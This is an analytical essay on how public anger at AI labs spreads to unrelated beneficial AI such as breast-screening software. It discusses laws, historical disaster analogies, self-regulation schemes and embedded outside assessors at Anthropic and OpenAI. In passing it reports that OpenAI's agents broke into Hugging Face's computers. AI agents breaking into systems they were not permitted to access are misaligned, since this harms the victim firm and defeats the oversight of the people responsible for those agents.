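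Democrats won in November, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors feared the result would slow data centre construction. Investors' expectations of Democrats don't show why people voted for them. An election in Georgia a year earlier gives clearer evidence of voters' motives. After a campaign about rising electricity bills, in which data centres featured heavily, voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices. Even there, people were voting on their bills rather than on AI labs.

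The federal government has taken the opposite approach. President Trump called New York's pause on data centres a "terrible decision" (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*). ABC News reported that in September he met AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, while telling his advisers to leave state rules on data centres out of their proposal for a national law. If that approach succeeds, states will find it harder to regulate the labs than to block their data centres, and people who are angry at the labs will have more reason to oppose the data centres.

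### Could one disaster end tolerance for all AI?

Some AI researchers worry about a more sudden change in public opinion. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, compares the risk to the airship *Hindenburg*, which burned in New Jersey in 1937 in front of newsreel cameras. He told The Guardian that airships were "a dead technology from that point on", as Landymore reports in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. His examples of an AI equivalent include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI decision that brings down a major company. He blames commercial pressure to release products before testing them properly.

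Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers the comparison with Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear plant where a reactor exploded in 1986. In D'Cruze (2023), *'A Chernobyl for AI' looms if artificial intelligence is kept unchecked*, he argued that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as the builders of a nuclear plant must show that it can survive an earthquake. The claim that Chernobyl destroyed the nuclear industry is the reporter's. Similarly, Stephen Casper of MIT remarked this June that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment", and Landymore (2026), in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"*, interpreted this as a fear that the public would turn against AI for good. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks an AI Chernobyl is only a matter of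 time, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, but he is predicting the disaster, not the reaction to it.

One disaster would end tolerance for all AI only if people turned against the kind of AI that caused it and then against other kinds. The historical evidence is much stronger for the first step than for the second.

The *Hindenburg* fire killed 36 people in 1937, fewer than either the crash of the British airship R101 in 1930 or that of the US Navy's *Akron* in 1933. Aeroplanes were already overtaking airships by then, and Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane two years later. The fire ended passenger travel by airship, but people kept flying in aeroplanes. The US Navy still used more than a hundred small, helium-filled airships in the Second World War.

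Chernobyl did more damage to its own industry. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang found in a 2024 working paper that growth in nuclear power slowed sharply worldwide afterwards, mainly in democracies, where voters could act on their fear. Italy closed all its reactors within four years. But France kept building, world nuclear electricity output was more than 50% higher 20 years later, and the last undamaged reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. Patients also kept accepting X-rays and radioactive injections, so the disaster did not end tolerance for everything nuclear.

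A backlash could spread more easily between uses of AI than from nuclear reactors to X-ray machines, because algorithms seem more alike to people and a fault in one AI model could affect thousands of products built on it. Governments can also stop a whole category of technology without a disaster, as the EU did with genetically modified crops. But widely used technology is harder to give up. About half of Americans have used AI to look something up, whereas few people had ever boarded an airship when the Hindenburg burned in 1937. A disaster caused by a lab's AI agents would more likely bring severe limits on agents than an end to AI cancer screening. The strongest argument that a backlash would harm beneficial AI is therefore that legislators writing a law in the month after a disaster may not think to exempt screening software.

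One AI chief executive has apparently reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because it would make governments regulate. Stuart Russell says the executive told him this privately, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The account is second-hand and the executive is unnamed, but there is some precedent for a disaster prompting regulation. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to warn one another about nuclear accidents.

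### The case for the backlash

People who welcome the backlash argue that it is producing rules that companies would otherwise have blocked, and that the rules mostly fall on the right firms. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are good evidence for this view, since all three target the biggest developers and leave medical software alone. But public anger can't be the only cause, because California and New York passed their laws in 2025, before the anger was at its worst. Illinois passed the strictest of the three in 2026.

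Laws that target only the largest AI developers or models can miss harm from smaller ones. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California frontier AI bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A law with a $500 million threshold does nothing about a start-up whose therapy chatbot gives harmful advice. Illinois needed a category-wide rule to reach that start-up, and anyone who thinks untested therapy bots are dangerous has a reason to want such a rule, whatever they think of OpenAI or Anthropic.

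Critics of the labs also suspect that warnings about spillover are self-serving, because opposing AI rules looks compassionate if the rules would lead to the deaths of cancer patients. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which he likened to murder. His firm later helped to fund Leading the Future. OpenAI's Sam Altman used cancer to argue for more data centres. In *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), he suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that without enough computing power someone would have to choose between them.

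The argument that regulation delays cures is weak against targeted laws. SB 53 doesn't cover the screening software, and a lab that publishes a safety plan can still work on cancer. AlphaFold, the best example of a lab's contribution to medicine, predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two Google DeepMind scientists a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind trained it with a tiny fraction of the computing power that would bring a model under SB 53. The argument is stronger against a pause on data centres if Altman is right that cures depend on the amount of computing power, but that is a guess about future research. Even if the data centres help cure cancer, most of their capacity will serve chatbots and office software.

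Unpopular AI companies that defend themselves by pointing to popular tools could damage trust in those tools, though no study has tested this. A company that answers every proposed rule by talking about cancer encourages people to associate cancer screening with the labs. After the next scandal, a patient reading a hospital's leaflet about AI screening may then be more likely to think of it.

### How to recognise contagion in a law

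A law can be broad for reasons other than contagion. In the early 1960s doctors found that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring makers of all new drugs to prove that they work, although most drug companies had done nothing wrong. This made sense because nobody could tell a good drug from a bad one without tests. Contagion is the better explanation when a law covers products that share a name with the harmful one but not its danger.

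New York's order is a weak example of contagion by this measure. It covers large data centres whatever they compute, including film streaming, but does not cover small ones that run only AI. A law shaped by anger at AI would more likely cover the small AI centres and exempt the streaming ones. Hochul had also acted on computing's energy use before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, eight days before its release, she signed a two-year moratorium on permits for new cryptocurrency mines that run on fossil-fuel power.

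Changes between drafts of a bill are better evidence of spreading distrust than the reasons lawmakers give, because they are harder to disguise. A legislator who is furious with OpenAI has good cause to talk about aquifers, since a court is more likely to uphold a law about water than one that punishes a company for its reputation. If a bill loses its research exemption, or its threshold drops from 50 megawatts to 5, in the weeks after a lab scandal unrelated to power or water, spreading distrust becomes a good explanation. New York's rules loosened instead, from a threshold of 20 megawatts in the June bill to 50 with exemptions in the July order. But the legislature wrote the bill and the governor wrote the order, so the change may reflect only their different politics.

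The timing of local moratoria across many places would be better evidence than one state's drafts. A researcher could count how many towns adopted data-centre moratoria each month before and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and compare that with local pauses on warehouses and factories that use similar amounts of land or power. A jump for data centres alone would suggest that anger at a lab had spread, unless electricity prices also rose sharply at the same time.

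A survey experiment could separate the two motives more clearly. Researchers would describe the same proposed data centre to everyone, with the same water use, power use and noise, but vary the owner between OpenAI, an unnamed cloud company and a university hospital. They would then ask whether the town should ban all data centres, and whether the ban should exempt medical research. If people who were told the owner was OpenAI were more willing to ban all data centres, the building itself could not explain the extra support.

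## What can limit the spillover, and should it be limited?

Frontier labs could limit spillover by having fewer scandals. But much of the damage from a lab's scandal falls on others, so the lab may spend too little on preventing one.

### Why a lab may not pay for prevention

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the management scholars King and Lenox compare an industry's reputation to a shared fishing ground, where each boat can do damage that hurts the others. *Banks' Reputation Commons* similarly describes how companies that depend on their industry's reputation all suffer when one of them seriously violates the public's expectations.

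Suppose an accident at one lab would make each of five labs, including itself, lose 10 units of goodwill, and each of twenty public projects, such as cancer-screening programmes, lose 2. The total loss would be 5 × 10 + 20 × 2 = 90 units. If the lab could prevent the accident by spending the equivalent of 15 units, everyone together would be 75 units better off. But the lab would save only 10 units of its own goodwill, so prevention would leave it 5 units worse off.

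The table shows how three arrangements change the lab's decision, assuming that the accident is certain without prevention.

| Arrangement | Lab's cost if it skips prevention | Lab's cost if it pays for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 |
| Liability for a tenth of the others' losses | 10 + 8 = 18 | 15 |
| Inspection that catches half of offenders, with a fine of 12 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 15 |
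| A club that expels offenders, where membership is worth 6 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 15 |

The lab would pay for prevention under any arrangement that adds more than 5 units to the cost of skipping it. Liability is hard to apply to reputational harm because courts rarely compensate bystanders who lose customers over someone else's scandal. But damages paid to direct victims also raise the cost of skipping prevention, so the lab would pay for prevention if the firm whose computers its agents broke into could win 6 units in court.

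A club is harder to hold together than the table suggests. Suppose each of the five labs risks an accident like this one. If each pays 15 to prevent its own, every lab avoids five losses of 10 and gains 35 overall. But a lab that quietly stops paying saves 15 and loses only 10, so each has a reason to cheat unless the others can detect and punish it. The club would also ignore losses to the public projects. If preventing an accident cost 60, it would still be worthwhile for everyone together, but the labs would not pay for it because they would lose only 50 from the accident.

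The competition effect also changes the calculation. If angry customers moved to rival labs, the offender might lose 20 instead of 10 and would then pay for prevention without outside pressure. Labs therefore have a stronger reason to be careful when the public can tell them apart.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined. INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other plants, regularly inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer charges less for plants with good grades.

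INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the agency its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. They cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. But the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit.

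Safer American plants did not protect the industry from an accident elsewhere. After Chernobyl, nuclear companies around the world set up a similar association in 1989.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox, favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% and unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

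The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Companies graded their own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it is and allowing for each plant's size and branch of the industry. Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than similar companies that did not. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the calculations they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is uncertain, partly because members may have reported their emissions more fully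 at the start. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members did become cleaner, but there is no sign that Responsible Care was the reason.

Yet Responsible Care may have helped the chemical industry's reputation. Michael Barnett and King reported in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this spillover shrank after the programme began. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem instead of fixing it. So a fall in spillover does not show that an industry has become safer.

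In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry later added outside verification and a way to discipline companies. He and his colleagues then found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King has a stake in this account, since he credits his own research with helping to prompt the reforms.

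### The labs' club and their outside assessors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members work together on safety research and share information about threats. The founding announcement provided for no inspections or penalties, which makes the Forum more like early Responsible Care than INPO. Regulation also limited competition between the nuclear companies in INPO, whereas an AI lab that slows down to be careful may lose customers to the others. Competition law also restricts the penalties that an association of rivals can impose.

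In October 2026 Anthropic gave inside access to assessors from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

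The assessors have already disagreed with Anthropic in public. The company has a threshold meant to give early warning of danger from AI that automates AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. A company that assessed itself, as chemical companies did, would have had little reason to publish that.

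But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

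Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. This is a bigger weakness than secrecy, since bank examiners and INPO also keep their findings confidential. Labs can also turn assessors away. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute.

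OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo will have six people there for four months and secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Sam Altman had promised assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The blogger Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

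Payment is another problem. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to assess it, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist.

| Scheme | Who checks | What happens to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|
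| INPO | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | Dearer insurance, and possible action by the government |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The companies themselves | Expulsion in theory, but never in practice |
| Frontier Model Forum, as founded | Nobody | Nothing |
| Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Outsiders, on terms agreed with each lab | Bad publicity |

The labs have outside assessors, which Responsible Care lacked for its first decade, but they don't face the kind of penalties that supported INPO. State laws such as Illinois's audit requirement could add some penalties, which would give auditors more influence over a lab than assessors who are there at its invitation.

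Nobody has tested whether outside assessment reduces distrust of other people's AI tools. It could do so by preventing accidents or by helping the public blame one lab instead of all of them. The second would require comparable results, but Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make comparison difficult, EconoTimes reports.

### What a single project can do

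The maker of the hospital's breast-screening software can't change how the labs behave, but it could try to separate itself from them by explaining how its product differs. In the Longoni experiments, people stopped generalising from one algorithm to another when they read that the two had little in common. But Roehm and Tybout found that a denial helped a competitor when a scandal had already spread to it, and backfired when the scandal had not. So a hospital would do better to answer patients who ask about OpenAI than to print "no connection with OpenAI" on every leaflet.

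The evidence for keeping a person in charge is mixed. It removed the extra suspicion in the Longoni experiments, but human review did not restore trust in people who admitted using AI. It usually takes staff time, though the Swedish screening programme kept radiologists in charge and still saved work, because the software sorted the scans by risk and most needed only one radiologist instead of two. A tired radiologist may also accept whatever the software marks, in which case the reassurance is false.

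In the University of Michigan's experiment, official approval made Americans more likely to choose a medical visit involving AI. But the cost of getting approval can keep small makers out, as it did with GM crops. Approval may also reassure people more than it should, because most AI devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a clinical trial. Nor does approval guarantee that a product can stay in use. Golden Rice had a permit when a court stopped farmers from growing it.

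The project could also avoid the word "AI", much as hospitals dropped "nuclear" from MRI. But in the disclosure experiments, trust fell further when someone else revealed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. If admitting it lowers trust in a hospital by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 30, keeping quiet loses the hospital less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 16/30, or about 53%. But a scandal over one hospital's hidden AI would make patients wonder what other hospitals are hiding, so secrecy puts a shared reputation at risk, just as a lab's accident does.

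A technology can be renamed without hiding what it is. "MRI" is an accurate description, and nobody hid the use of a magnet from patients. A leaflet could say that "software marks areas for the radiologist to check", and staff could confirm that the software is AI whenever a patient asks. This is more honest than choosing a name to stop patients from asking, but some patients who would want to know that the software is AI would still not find out.

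Finally, a project could refuse the labs' models and money. There is little evidence that this wins over the public. Wikipedia's editors rejected AI summaries even though the model came from a little-known Canadian company. Independence seems to matter more for organisations that judge the labs, as the dispute over OpenAI's funding of Epoch AI's test suggests. Changing models is expensive for a medical tool, and its maker may have to settle for a weaker model. The better reason to refuse is that the tool would no longer depend on a lab's security or on its decisions about the model.

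### When the distrust is deserved

If a doctor uses a note-writing assistant built on an AI lab's model, the doctor's patients have good reason to care how that lab behaves. If the hospital persuaded them that the lab's scandals had nothing to do with them, it would be misleading them.

One way to tell deserved distrust from undeserved distrust is to ask whether the scandal would still matter to someone who knew exactly how the tool worked. A security breach at the lab would still matter to patients whose doctors use the assistant, but usually not to patients whose scans the breast-screening software reads. Patients can't apply this test unless vendors disclose whose model they use, so that disclosure would help them more than general reassurance about AI.

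### When good works help the labs

Reputation also spreads in the other direction, from beneficial uses to the labs. The Nobel Prize for AlphaFold reflects well on Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In 2025 OpenAI's foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. The work may be sincere and valuable, but it also improves the image of the companies that pay for it.

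Evidence from other industries suggests that good works protect a company when it gets into trouble. Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen studied 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against companies and reported in 2009 that share prices fell less at companies with a record of helping their communities or society. They measured only investors' reactions, but if the public reacts similarly, a lab known for cancer research might lose 7 units instead of 10 from the accident in the worked example, and would have even less reason to spend 15 on preventing it.

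The labs have not used this advantage much yet, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, told Axios that the first company to understand communication would win. He may be right commercially, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that an industry's reputation can improve before its behaviour does.

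People who want to protect medical AI from the labs' scandals should, to be consistent, also object when labs use medical AI to excuse their conduct. For example, someone who thinks a break-in is no reason to distrust a cancer tool should not accept the tool as an excuse for the break-in.

### Should beneficial uses be shielded?

The main argument for shielding beneficial uses is that patients would otherwise suffer for something they did not do. The detection rates in the Swedish trial imply that, of every 1,000 breast cancers, radiologists with AI would find about 67 more at screening than two radiologists without it, though some of these might never have caused harm. If 2.5% of women refused the software, as in the hypothetical scandal, and had two radiologists read their scans instead, screening would miss about two more cancers per 1,000. If the hospital did not buy the software, screening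 would miss about 67 more.

The main argument against shielding is that public anger disciplines the labs, and protecting their most popular uses would weaken that discipline. The worked example supports this only in part. Shielding the twenty public projects would save 40 units, but the offending lab would still lose 10, so its incentive to prevent accidents would not change. Shielding a lab's own medical products would weaken that incentive, because the lab would lose less.

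Opponents of shielding could reply that hospitals and scientists who suffer from the labs' scandals have a reason to demand stricter rules. Together the twenty projects lose almost as much as the five labs, so they could be a powerful lobby. But they can lobby without first losing patients, and their lobbying does not help a woman whose cancer goes undetected.

A better objection to some methods of shielding, such as hiding the AI or dismissing every worry as irrational, is that they take a decision away from patients. Patients are entitled to make that decision, even for reasons their doctors think are poor. If a woman refuses the AI, the hospital can have two radiologists read her scan, as they did before. A board that rejects the software for fear of bad press also takes the decision away from patients, including those who would have accepted it.
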